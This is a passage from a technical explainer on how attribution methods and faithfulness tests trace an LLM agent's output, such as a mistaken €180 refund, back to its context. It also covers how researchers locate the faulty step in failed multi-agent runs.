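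TokenShapley works well for finding where a number, a name or a date came from. In the refund run, the words before "180" in the order record would probably resemble the words before "180" in the call, so the order record would get the credit. But the score describes the lookup, which is separate from the language model. By definition, a context token can get a positive score only if it is identical to the output token. The "€200" on the policy page could therefore never get credit for "180", even if the model would not have issued the refund without it. For an auditor, TokenShapley is more a way to find Derive links (where a value was copied from) than a test of influence.

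### ContextCite: a linear model fitted to random ablations

ContextCite keeps the model's own probabilities and saves computation by testing a small random selection of contexts. Its procedure is as follows:

1. Create about 32 altered contexts, tossing a coin for each source to decide whether to keep it.
2. Have the model compute the probability p of the original output in each altered context.
3. Convert p to log(p / (1 − p)), called its logit, which can take any value, whereas p must lie between 0 and 1.
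4. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from the list of sources that were present. Each source's coefficient is its score.

In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 altered contexts were enough for ContextCite to estimate a coefficient for each of the context's 98 sentences. Ordinarily this would take more measurements, but ContextCite's fitting method, LASSO, penalises nonzero coefficients and so sets most of them to zero. This is reasonable when only a few sources matter, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues found for most of the statements they examined. In the Antarctica example only two sentences mattered, and removing both had about the same effect as the two separate removals added together. If an output depended a little on each of 50 sentences, 32 measurements would be too few.

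Duplicates are less of a problem than in leave-one-out, because about a quarter of the random contexts omit both copies of the policy page. But a linear model cannot represent the fact that either copy is enough, so it would wrongly predict a drop when only one is removed.

ContextCite's scores are also on a different scale, logits. On that scale, removing the order record from the full refund context changes the result by 6.7 instead of 5, and removing the policy page changes it by 4.7 instead of 3. An auditor can compare how the two methods rank the sources, but not the scores themselves.

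### Gradients: estimating the effect from a slope

Someone with access to the model's weights can estimate each token's influence without removing any tokens. A language model turns each input token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient of log p(R | C) measures how fast the log-probability would change as each of those numbers changes. One backward pass, which works through the model's calculation in reverse, can compute the gradients for all input tokens.

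Input times gradient multiplies each number in a token's embedding by the slope of the output with respect to that number, then adds up the products. The result estimates how much the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the slope stayed the same all the way. This estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose an output rises one for one with an input x until x reaches 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the score is 0, but the output would fall by 1 if x fell to 0. Similarly, a policy page that has made the model almost certain can score near zero even if removing it would change the output, because slightly weakening the page would barely change the output.

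Integrated gradients, published in 2017, reduces this problem by averaging the slope along a path from a baseline x₀ to the actual input:

```
score = (x − x₀) × average slope between x₀ and x
```

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the correct answer. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the output at the actual input and the output at the baseline. The analyst still has to choose a baseline, and the points along the path are mixtures that do not correspond to any real text. For example, *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) uses the embedding of an end-of-text marker as the baseline and takes 20 steps from it.

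### Attention, and AT2's weights for each head

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which contain many components called attention heads. When the model computes the next token, each head assigns weights to the previous tokens that control how much information it takes from each one. Using these weights as attribution scores is convenient because the model already computes them. The usual method averages the weights over all heads. Attention rollout, a more elaborate version, follows them from layer to layer.

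The averages are unreliable. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared them with ContextCite and found that they performed almost as well on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini, another small model. An auditor using a different model couldn't know in advance how well the averages would work.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, trace the problem to differences between heads. They asked a model for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal in a report of an American football game. While the model wrote its answer, one head gave high weights to the lengths of his three field goals, but two others attended to seemingly unrelated parts of the report. An average mixes the useful head with the rest. Their method, AT2, therefore learns a coefficient θ for each head:

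```
score(i) = Σ  θ(h) × (attention of head h to source i)

summed over all heads h
```

AT2 learns the coefficients from random ablations like ContextCite's, with 32 for each of 2,000 training examples. This one-time step takes about 64,000 passes through the model. After that, AT2 can score a new output without ablations, in less than half the time of a single pass. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task at hand, so the shop would not need to collect 2,000 refund conversations first. The shop would need new coefficients for a different model, since they describe the heads of one particular model.

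AT2's score predicts the effect of an ablation. For a disputed refund, the shop could use AT2 to find the likely sources and then check the top two or three by removing them.

### CAGE: influence that passes through the model's own text

Suppose that at step 6 the model wrote in its reasoning that the refund was under €200 and needed no approval, and then produced refund(180). The model could rely on that sentence when writing the call, so removing the policy page but keeping the sentence might hardly change the call's probability. The page would then get a low score even though the sentence was based on the page. AT2 can treat reasoning sentences as sources and show that this one mattered, but an auditor would still want to know where the sentence came from.

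Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE, published in December 2025, traces influence back to the prompt. It uses any other attribution method to score the influence of all earlier text, including generated text, on each generated piece. It then sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each piece sum to 1. Finally, it multiplies these shares along every path from the prompt to the output and adds up the products.

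The shares in this refund example are invented. The call depends 60% on the reasoning sentence, 20% on the order record, 10% on the policy page and 10% on the customer's message. The reasoning sentence depends 70% on the policy page, 20% on the order record and 10% on the message.

| Source | Direct | Through the reasoning sentence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy page | 0.10 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.52 |
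| Order record | 0.20 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Customer's message | 0.10 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.16 |

By direct influence alone, the order record comes first and the policy page ties for last. With the indirect path included, the policy page accounts for more than half. For longer texts, one matrix formula does the same job. If A contains the direct shares and I is the identity matrix, the total shares are

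```
Y = A (I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …
```

where A covers paths with one link, A² paths with two links, and so on. Walker and Ewetz call the result an "attribution graph", but its nodes are pieces of text, so it is neither a decision graph nor one of the interpretability graphs with the same name.

CAGE's rescaling has two drawbacks for an audit. Setting negative scores to zero hides any source that counted against the output, such as a current policy page that the model processed but didn't follow. Walker and Ewetz removed negative values because they made the sums unstable, with signs flipping and influences cancelling out. The shares must also sum to 1, so the prompt always gets full credit, even when the output mostly reflects a habit from training. Leave-one-out would be more informative in that case because it would give every source a score near 0. The shares describe dependence between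 pieces of text, and Walker and Ewetz present CAGE as an abstraction of how influence spreads, not as an account of the model's internal computation.

### From token scores to sentence scores

Gradients and attention give a score for every token, but auditors usually want one score per sentence or document. Walker and Ewetz pair each token in the source sentence with each token in the output sentence, then average the scores of all the pairs. Other researchers add up the scores of the source's tokens.

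Choosing between sums and averages can reverse the ranking of sources. Suppose the policy page has 400 tokens, of which three score 1 and the rest 0, while the customer's message has 20 tokens with a combined score of 1. The page ranks higher by sum (3 against 1), but the message ranks higher by average (0.05 against 0.0075) because the page's many irrelevant tokens dilute the three that mattered. With sums, a long document can reach a high total from many tiny scores that are mostly noise. Ablation methods avoid the problem by removing the whole source at once, so they are a better choice when sources differ greatly in length.

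### What access each method needs

| Access | Methods |
|---|---|
| The model's weights, or software that exposes its internal values | Input times gradient, integrated gradients, attention scores, AT2 |
| The log-probability of a chosen output in an altered context | Leave-one-out, Shapley values, ContextCite |
| Text only | Repeated sampling, similarity-based Shapley values, trained surrogates |

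CAGE needs whatever its underlying method needs, and TokenShapley needs numerical encodings of the context and the response.

A company that runs an open model on its own servers can use all of these methods. A company that calls a commercial model through an API normally gets no weights, gradients or attention weights. Access to log-probabilities depends on the provider and the model, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* notes that they are much easier to get from a model that runs locally. An API that returns log-probabilities may return them only for tokens the model has generated. Leave-one-out can't work with those alone, because it needs the log-probability of the old output, refund(180), in a new context where the model might write something else. A company should therefore check whether its provider will return log-probabilities for text that the caller supplies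 before it promises attribution scores to an auditor.

If the shop can see only the output text, it can rerun step 6 many times with and without the policy page and count how often refund(180) appears. With the invented figures above, the call would appear in about 82 of 100 runs with the page and about 4 of 100 without it, which gives a score close to 3. Removing the order record would leave perhaps one refund in 100 runs or none, so the shop would learn only that the order record's score is large. Counting works for tool calls because they are short and either match or don't, whereas a long written reply almost never comes out the same way twice.

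For longer outputs, *llmSHAP* (2025) describes a version of Shapley values that needs only text. The software generates a new answer for each set of sources and uses the answer's similarity to the full-context answer as v. Because models answer somewhat randomly, some guarantees of Shapley values can fail. For example, two identical policy pages could get different scores by chance.

### Surrogates trained on text alone

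All of these text-only tests need new calls to the model for every output they explain. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (August 2026) move the calls to a training phase in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*. They collect prompts and responses from the commercial model and train a surrogate, a much smaller network, to tell real pairs from false ones. Some false pairs combine a prompt with a response from a human or another model. Others combine part of a prompt with part of an unrelated response, so that the surrogate has to learn which sentences belong together.

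A second small network, the interpreter, then learns to select prompt sentences. The surrogate rewards it when the selected sentences fit the output sentence well and the remaining ones fit it badly, and a penalty discourages it from selecting too many. Rezaee and colleagues used 20,000 calls to the commercial model for training, after which the interpreter needs no more. A text-only version of LIME, an older method that fits a simple model to altered inputs, needed 1,000 calls per prompt, so beyond 20 prompts it required more calls in total than the surrogate.

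The selections were tested on short biographies that models wrote from lists of facts. Each target sentence's score was how well it survived when the model received only the selected facts, minus how well it survived without them. A higher score means a better selection.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate and interpreter | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| Text-only LIME | 0.131 | 0.250 |
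| The model's own explanation | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 |

Rezaee and colleagues conclude that their method beats the models' explanations of themselves, but on this measure it does so for Llama and not for Gemma. LIME did slightly better than the surrogate on both models, so the surrogate's advantage over LIME is that it needs no new calls. For GPT-4o mini, the one closed model they tried to explain, they report how closely the method's selections agree with scores from other language models. This is weaker evidence because those models could be wrong in the same way about what mattered.

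The surrogate also measures something a little different from leave-one-out. It learns which prompt sentences usually go with which response sentences, and Rezaee and colleagues describe the result as observational, not causal. In the refund run, it might select the sentence with the €200 limit because such sentences often precede refunds, even if this refund would have gone through without it. The surrogate is also specific to the task it was trained on. A shop with thousands of similar conversations could use one to decide which to examine, but for a single disputed refund, the shop would do better to remove the policy page and run the step again.

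## Do attribution scores match what the model responds to?

Leave-one-out removes a source and measures how the output changes. Most other attribution methods only predict that effect, and they can be wrong. Researchers call an attribution faithful if its high scores fall on the parts of the input that drive the output. To test this, they usually alter the input according to the scores and measure how much the probability of the original output changes.

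### Removing the top-scored text, or keeping nothing else

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output's log-probability when a tester removes the top-scored tokens. If those tokens mattered, the drop should be large. Sufficiency is the drop when the tester keeps only those tokens, and it should be small if they held most of what the model needed. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* defines the two tests in this way:

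```
comprehensiveness = log p(R | C) − log p(R | C without the top-scored tokens)
sufficiency       = log p(R | C) − log p(R | the top-scored tokens alone)
```

The tests work equally well on whole sources. Suppose, as in the Shapley example, that the order record adds 5 to the log-probability of refund(180), the policy page adds 3 and the customer's message adds 1. The log-probability is then −9.2 with no sources and −0.2 with all three. Two attribution methods disagree about which two sources matter most:

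| | Top two sources | Log-probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Log-probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | Order record, policy page | −8.2 | 8 | −1.2 | 1 |
| Method B | Policy page, customer's message | −4.2 | 4 | −5.2 | 5 |

Method A does better on both tests. Comprehensiveness, like leave-one-out, handles duplicates poorly. If there are two copies of the policy page and a method correctly ranks one of them first, the method scores 0 when the tester removes only that copy, because the other copy remains.

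### Comparing an explanation with random ones

Both tests assume that the probability falls because the model has lost information, but it may also fall because the altered text is strange. If a tester cuts the film review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" to "gorgeous seductive", the input is unlike most of the model's training text. Almost any deletion makes the text somewhat strange, so a large drop in probability is weak evidence that the deleted words were important.

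Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, therefore compare each explanation with random selections of the same size. Their procedure is a version of the sufficiency test:

1. Keep the 20% of tokens with the highest scores. Either delete the others or replace them with tokens from other examples, leaving out words that would give the answer away.
2. Calculate how much of the original prediction survives, on a scale where 0 is the model's score for an empty input and 1 is its score for the full input.
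3. Do the same for 50 random sets of tokens.
4. Report the win rate, the percentage of random sets that the explanation beats. A useless explanation should win about half the time.

In the film review example, the model's score for "positive" is 0.78 on the full text and 0.50 on an empty input. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, so (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the prediction remains. The two words beat 46 of the 50 random sets, a win rate of 92%. If the tester replaces the other words instead of deleting them, the explanation stays the same, but the input becomes "gorgeous a seductive an". The score is then 0.61, so only 39% of the prediction remains, and the win rate is 68%.

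Basu and Chakraborty ran the test on seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They used four English datasets and two kinds of attribution, attention and gradients, for a total of 56 combinations. With deletion, 18 of the 56 had a win rate below 50%. By my count of their results, 14 of those 18 used gradients.

Six of the 18 results are close, between 47% and 50%, but others are clear failures. On the "gorgeous, witty, seductive" review, the gradient method gave its top score for Llama 3.1 8B to the word "a" and did worse than every random set.

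The choice between deleting and replacing can matter more than the choice of attribution method. These win rates are for attention scores:

| Model and task | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, whether one sentence follows from another | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, the same task | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| GPT-2, short film reviews | 60.6% | 52.4% |

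The first result looks excellent when tokens are deleted but worse than chance when they are replaced. Basu and Chakraborty treat 55% as the lowest win rate that counts as positive evidence, and switching from deletion to replacement moved the result across that threshold in five of the 28 attention combinations. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both figures and treating the gap as uncertainty about the explanation. The Qwen result is more convincing than the first Llama result because its gap is smaller, even though its deletion figure is lower.

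The win rates vary just as widely in other languages. Across French, German, Hindi, Chinese, Turkish and Arabic, attention scores had win rates from 12.0% to 82.7%. Both extremes are for German, but they come from different models and different ways of altering the text, so the range can't be used to rank languages. The datasets also differ between languages. When Basu and Chakraborty translated the same English reviews into French and German, GPT-2's win rates were 37.6% and 34.1%, compared with 15.8% and 52.4% on texts originally written in those languages. Individual figures should also be read with some caution, because the paper gives both 15.8% and 49.0% for GPT-2's attention scores on French with the same share of tokens kept.

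The results also depend on how the instructions are worded. For GPT-2 on short English reviews, the win rate of attention scores ranged from 43.4% to 72.7% across five phrasings of the same request. A team that validated an attribution method on one prompt would have to test it again after rewriting the prompt.

An auditor can't judge faithfulness by eye either. For three of the models, Basu and Chakraborty compared win rates with how well the top-scored words matched the words people had marked as relevant. They found almost no correlation (below 0.04 in absolute value). A heatmap that highlights the €200 limit looks convincing because a person would look there, but that isn't evidence that the model used the limit.

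Without the random comparison, a tester would miss many of these failures. Basu and Chakraborty also tried both approaches on 120 set-ups in which the units were sentences of a model's reasoning text. Raw comprehensiveness and win rates gave different verdicts in 53 cases, and in 49 of those the raw score was more favourable. For one 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the raw score was 0.95 but the win rate was only 19%, because removing random sentences usually did at least as much damage.

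### Methods that win by keeping more text

Some researchers try to avoid mutilated text with "soft" tests, which use each token's score as the probability that it stays in the input. A token with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of staying, and otherwise the tester sets its embedding to zero. Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that a method can do well on such a test just by giving every token a high score.

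Suppose one method scores four tokens 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, and another scores them 0.81, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.09. The second set is the first squared, so the ranking is identical. But the first method keeps 60% of the tokens on average and the second about 40%, so the model receives more of the input under the first method and its output will usually stay closer to the original.

Huang and Chan found this effect in practice with Llama 3.1 8B on film reviews:

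| Scores | Words kept on average | Soft sufficiency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Input times gradient | 19 | 0.086 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |

Random numbers beat all three real methods because they kept at least four times as many words. To remove this advantage, Huang and Chan raise every score to a power α, chosen separately for each method so that all methods keep the same share of the text:

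```
average of s(i)^α over all tokens = π
```

Here s(i) is the score of token i and π is the share to keep. In the four-token example, the two methods' scores are identical, as they should be, when α is 2 for the first method and 1 for the second. The tester then repeats the comparison for values of π from 5% to 95%.

With this correction, random scores ranked last on sufficiency, averaged over five datasets, for both main models (Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B). But on comprehensiveness, random scores still beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. The real methods had an advantage over random scores only when the test kept or removed more than about half of the text. Auditors mostly look at the few highest scores, where this test supports the methods least. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods rank the top tokens badly or the model needs more context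 to do the task.

The correction makes comparisons between methods fairer, but an input with zeroed embeddings is still unlike ordinary text, as Huang and Chan acknowledge.

### What CAGE gains, and how other methods compare

CAGE, which follows influence through the model's own text, improves on simpler attributions in its published tests. Walker and Ewetz ran five attribution methods with and without CAGE on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

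One test of CAGE used arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added, and measured whether the attribution for the final answer covered the relevant ones. A relevant sentence counted as covered if its share of the attribution was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. CAGE raised coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. On Llama 3 8B, coverage rose from 0.26 to 0.44 when the underlying method replaced one sentence at a time, but fell from 0.16 to 0.15 with integrated gradients, so CAGE can't make up for a poor underlying method. Coverage also assumes that the model used every sentence a person would need, so a faithful attribution would score badly if the model took a shortcut.

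The 40% figure is therefore about coverage, and the gains in faithfulness were smaller. To test faithfulness, Walker and Ewetz replaced the prompt's sentences with end-of-text markers one after another, starting with the highest score, and measured how quickly the output's probability fell. CAGE did better in every comparison, across all four models and three datasets. The average improvement was 16% on the arithmetic problems and, for the two 8-billion-parameter models, 11% on the other two datasets, one of which required combining facts from a long passage. However, some of the underlying methods also replaced text with end-of-text markers. Given the ICE results, it would be useful to repeat the comparison with a different replacement and with random scores.

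Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, do include random scores. Their method, LTP, starts from the output token and works backwards through the model in a single pass. They measured the probability of the correct answer when only the top-scored tokens remained, then subtracted its probability when those tokens were missing. A higher number is better. On Llama 3.1 8B the results, in percentage points, were:

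| Scores | Completing a fact | Answering from a passage | Judging a film review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Plain gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Input times gradient | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Average attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

The middle column is the most encouraging for an auditor. When the answer is in one place in a document, as with the refund limit, several methods find it far better than chance. In a film review, many words carry the sentiment, so removing a few of them has little effect and the methods are harder to tell apart. The plain gradient was worse than random on two of the three tasks.

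*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* compares its own score with five other methods and finds it better or nearly as good in most cases. That comparison covers six models with fewer than 2 billion parameters and only seven prompts, too few to rank the methods.

Basu and Chakraborty's 120 set-ups with reasoning text used ten models through APIs, including closed commercial ones. The other tests all use open models, because gradients and attention scores require them. Most of these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer. The largest are a Qwen 2.5 model with 32 billion, tested by Jantsch and colleagues, and a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion, tested by Huang and Chan. Most of the tasks are short, and many have a one-word answer. None resembles an agent that reads several documents and calls a payment tool. Every team except Basu and Chakraborty was also testing a method of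 its own. None of these tests shows whether the successes and failures of input scores carry over to a company's application built on a current commercial model, so the company has reason to check a method on that application.

### What no attribution score can guarantee

Better tests can identify better methods, but *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Blair Bilodeau and colleagues, PNAS, 2024) proves a limit on what some of the most popular ones can guarantee. The result covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the total change in the output from a baseline. It is linear if adding two models' outputs together also adds their scores. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties, which their supporters usually count as strengths.

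The theorem also assumes that the model could be any of a fairly rich set of functions, a condition that neural networks easily meet. Under these assumptions, someone who sees only the scores may do no better than random guessing on questions such as whether changing an input would raise or lower the output.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose the only input that varies is the limit on the policy page, with a baseline of €0, and two models give refund(180) these log-probabilities:

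| Limit on the page | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | −3.2 | −3.2 |
| €100 | −3.2 | −0.2 |
| €200 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Model A compares the refund with the limit, whereas Model B grants the refund whenever the page mentions any limit above zero. In both models, the log-probability rises by 3 when the limit goes from €0 to €200, so any complete method must give the limit a score of 3. The shop therefore can't use the score to find out whether the current limit of €100 would have prevented the refund, which it would have done only with Model A.

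The theorem is about the worst case, and it rules out a general guarantee that integrated gradients work. They can still work well on a particular model and task, as they did for answers drawn from a passage in the test by Jantsch and colleagues. Anyone who relies on these scores therefore needs separate evidence that they work for the model in question.

The shop can answer its question by changing €200 to €100 and having the model score the call again. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly conclude that, for a precisely defined question, simply running the model repeatedly can work better than more complex attribution methods. The theorem doesn't apply to an ablation because an ablation measures only the effect of one stated change on one output, without inferring it from a score.

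### Training a model to cope with missing text

If altered inputs are the problem, one solution is to train models on them. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that attribution is reliable only if the scores predict what happens when someone alters the input, and if the model has seen such altered inputs in training. Ordinary language models don't meet the second condition because they learn to continue complete text and never learn what a gap means. For example, in Basu and Chakraborty's results with GPT-2 on short reviews, attention scores had a win rate of about 60% when the other words were deleted, but only 13% when a placeholder replaced them.

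Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to restore randomly chosen tokens hidden behind a placeholder. The share of hidden tokens varied from almost none to almost all, so the placeholder came to mean "no information here". An analyst can therefore use it to remove a token without creating an input unlike those the model was trained on.

This answers the objection about strange inputs well, but Steerling-8B's own input scores don't take full advantage of it. They are integrated gradients with the placeholder as the baseline. Madsen and colleagues describe the path from the placeholder to the real token as one the model was trained on, but training covers only the two ends, not the mixtures of placeholder and word in between. Integrated gradients are also complete and linear, so the impossibility theorem still applies to them. Replacing a source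 with placeholders and scoring the output again would avoid both problems. The paper's four interpretability metrics concern a separate part of the model, which represents human-readable concepts, and do not measure whether the input scores are more faithful than those of an ordinary model.

The loss in performance is moderate. Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. The larger obstacle is that a company has to adopt a model trained in this way. It could instead fine-tune an existing open model on inputs with hidden tokens, but Madsen and colleagues expect this to give weaker guarantees. Basu and Chakraborty also object that if someone fine-tunes a copy of the model only for the test, the results describe the copy. A shop auditing a disputed refund needs to test the model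 that issued the refund.

### What an auditor can claim, and the check to run first

An auditor who receives attribution scores should first change the top-ranked source and rescore the same output with the same model. Whole documents are easier to remove cleanly than single tokens. In the refund run, the auditor could replace the policy page with the search tool's usual "no results" message, which the agent probably receives sometimes anyway.

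One replacement isn't enough, because the ICE results depended so much on which replacement was used. The auditor could also substitute a page of similar length about delivery times. Suppose the log-probability of refund(180) falls from −0.2 to −3.2 with the "no results" message and to −3.0 with the delivery page. Then the content of the policy page evidently mattered. If it fell only to −0.4 with the delivery page, the model would have needed some page but not this particular one, and the auditor should not blame the €200 limit.

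A claim about a single sentence also needs a comparison with chance. If the page has 30 sentences, the auditor can remove each in turn and check whether removing the one with the limit has the largest effect. This takes 30 short calls to the model and is more informative than testing a random sample of sentences.

After these checks, the auditor can write that replacing the policy page with a "no results" message, with everything else in the context unchanged, reduced the probability of refund(180) from 82% to 4%. The auditor should also report the model version and both replacements. The auditor should not claim that the page accounts for a third of the decision, even if its Shapley value is 3 out of a total of 9, because that share depends on the method and the baseline. The auditor also should not conclude from a low score that the customer's message had no effect, unless they have also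 removed the message together with any source that repeats it.

Sometimes the check is impossible, for example because the provider has withdrawn the model. The auditor can then use the scores to decide which documents to read first, but should not present them as a finding about what influenced the refund.

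## Can the record show where a run went wrong?

An attribution score explains one output of one model call, so someone must first choose which call to examine. When the shop discovers that its agent should not have refunded €180, it has eight recorded steps to choose from. Fault localisation means finding the step where a failed run went wrong and the component responsible, such as the search tool or one of several cooperating agents. Researchers usually call this "failure attribution", which is easily confused with token attribution.

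### More than one step can be the error

The first visible sign of trouble in the refund run is at step 7, where the payment system confirms a payment above the limit. The payment system carried out the agent's request as given. That request came from the model call at step 6 and was consistent with the policy page in the model's context, but that page was outdated and had been returned by the search at step 3. The run doesn't record who left the page in the index.

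*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a common definition of a "decisive error": a step that, if corrected, would turn the failure into a success once the rest of the run unfolded from there. Several steps can meet this condition, so benchmarks take the earliest. In the refund run, a correct search result at step 3 would have given the model a limit of €100, and the model would probably have asked for approval. A correct output at step 6 would also have prevented the refund, but step 3 counts as the decisive error because it came first.

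Other definitions of the decisive mistake give different answers. Suppose the shop had put a check between steps 6 and 7 to compare every refund with the current limit, and the check passed the €180 refund by mistake. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does not count a mistake as decisive while a later component still has the job of catching it, so under its definition the decisive mistake would be the check's. AgentScope, the tool presented in *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026), selects the error that best explains the bad outcome, which could well be the model's request at step 6.

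The repair depends on which step is considered faulty. The shop could remove the old page, fix the check, or tell the agent to confirm which policy is in force. An audit report that names a faulty step should therefore state how it defines a fault.

### Why the origin is easy to miss

After an agent makes an error, it works from a context that contains that error, and its later steps can look much worse than the original one. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and landed on an irrelevant page. Its later attempts to recover also went wrong. Someone looking for the most obviously bad step will probably pick one of those attempts instead of the click that led to them all.

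The step where an error starts can also look like ordinary work. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) discusses a run in which agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a correct table at step 12. At step 16 another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in one ranking, and used the film below it instead. The resulting count, five instead of six, first appeared at step 19, but a reviewer has to compare step 16 with the table from step 12 to find the mistake.

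### Models that read the whole trace

Much of the research on automating this search starts from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs in which people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The runs come from 127 multi-agent systems (Zhu and Pu, *TelemetrySuffBench*, 2026). In early results reported by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o identified the responsible agent in only 51.1% to 54.3% of runs and the exact step in only 12.5% to 13.5%.

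Part of the problem was that Who&When contains what each agent wrote, but not the full context it received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the runs, developers could not reliably locate the error from these outputs. They therefore built their own benchmark, TraceElephant, with 220 failed runs from three systems that search the web, answer questions or repair software. Their middleware saved the full input to every model call, and they also kept metadata such as the agents' instructions, the available tools and the system's code.

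In the main test, GPT-4o worked as an agent that could list every step's output and open any step to read its input. The table gives its accuracy when the researchers withheld parts of the record.

| What the model could read | Responsible component | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Everything except metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Everything except inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither metadata nor inputs | 54% | 17% |

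The inputs matter most for finding the exact step where a run went wrong. Without them, a reader sees the order in which agents acted but not what information each agent had. This is a good reason to save the full context, which the OpenTelemetry defaults leave out.

With the full trace, the model identified the correct component in 65.9% of runs but the correct step in only 30.3%. It had also been given the correct answer to the original task or, for software repairs, the test results. Without this information, its accuracy fell to 59.1% for the component and 26.1% for the step. An auditor who doesn't yet know that the limit was €100 also lacks this information.

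Early errors can be the hardest to find. In one of the three systems, Magentic-One, an "orchestrator" plans the work and assigns it to other agents. Magentic-One's errors were concentrated in the early steps, but the model located only 8% of the errors in the first third of its runs, compared with 52% of those in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan often becomes visible only after work based on it has failed.

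People also disagree about the right step. Three annotators, each with at least a year's experience developing and debugging such systems, marked the TraceElephant runs. Before they discussed their answers, their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. They then settled the uncertain cases by consensus. Some of the model's answers that were counted as wrong may therefore be steps that an experienced developer would have defended.

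Bi and colleagues found similar ambiguity in Who&When, whose labels generally mark the first mistake. They reviewed AgentScope's answers with GPT-5.1 and found that many identified a later step in the same chain of errors, such as submitting a wrong answer. The benchmark counts these as failures, although the later step would be more useful for some audits.

### Which saved fields the diagnosis needs

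To test individual fields, Zhu and Pu generated 216 runs with planted faults and 96 clean ones. In each run, an application has to update one record, such as an order. In the faulty runs, one component selects a reference to a different record. The reference is valid, so the later steps work normally and update the wrong record. A final check then finds the mismatch.

Given the full trace, five models found the faulty step in 33.8% to 97.2% of the faulty runs. Zhu and Pu then removed most of the content but kept details such as step identities, tool names, statuses and the links between steps. The models still detected nearly every fault, scoring 99.5% to 100% on a measure that penalises both missed faults and false alarms. But they found the faulty step in at most 0.5% of cases, and almost all their answers instead named the step that updated the wrong record.

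In a second experiment, the researchers removed one kind of information at a time. Without the component's decision (the reference it had selected), every model's accuracy fell to zero. Without the information that links each reference to a record, accuracy fell to between 9% and 66%. Removing tool inputs and state changes did much less harm, and four of the five models did at least as well without them, so more logging is not always better. In the refund run, the shop would most need to know which policy page the search selected, which version it was and which step used it.

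The runs in this experiment come in pairs that differ only in where the fault enters. Once the decision is removed, the records of the two runs are identical, so no method could be right about more than half of the runs. The models scored zero instead of half because they nearly always chose the step where the wrong reference took effect. The experiment therefore proves that a record can lack the evidence needed to locate a fault, but it doesn't measure how often real records do. A small second test used the same design with another kind of fault and had the same result.

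Zhu and Pu used the same conservative set of fields for the two reduced versions labeled "OpenTelemetry-compatible" and "OpenInference-compatible". Both standards also allow applications to save content, so the near-zero accuracy doesn't apply to every application that follows one of them.

Faults were also easier to detect in the test than they would be for the shop. Every faulty test run ended with a failed check, which the models could usually see. In the refund run, every step reported success, so a model looking for failed steps would find nothing wrong.

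Natural failures were also much harder. Zhu and Pu gave the same five models 218 runs from TraceElephant. The models found the decisive step in only 9.6% to 24.3% of the runs, and in none when the content was hidden. Some of the gap may arise because the researchers shortened each long request to 3,000 characters. Still, the best model's 97.2% on planted faults does not show what an auditor can expect.

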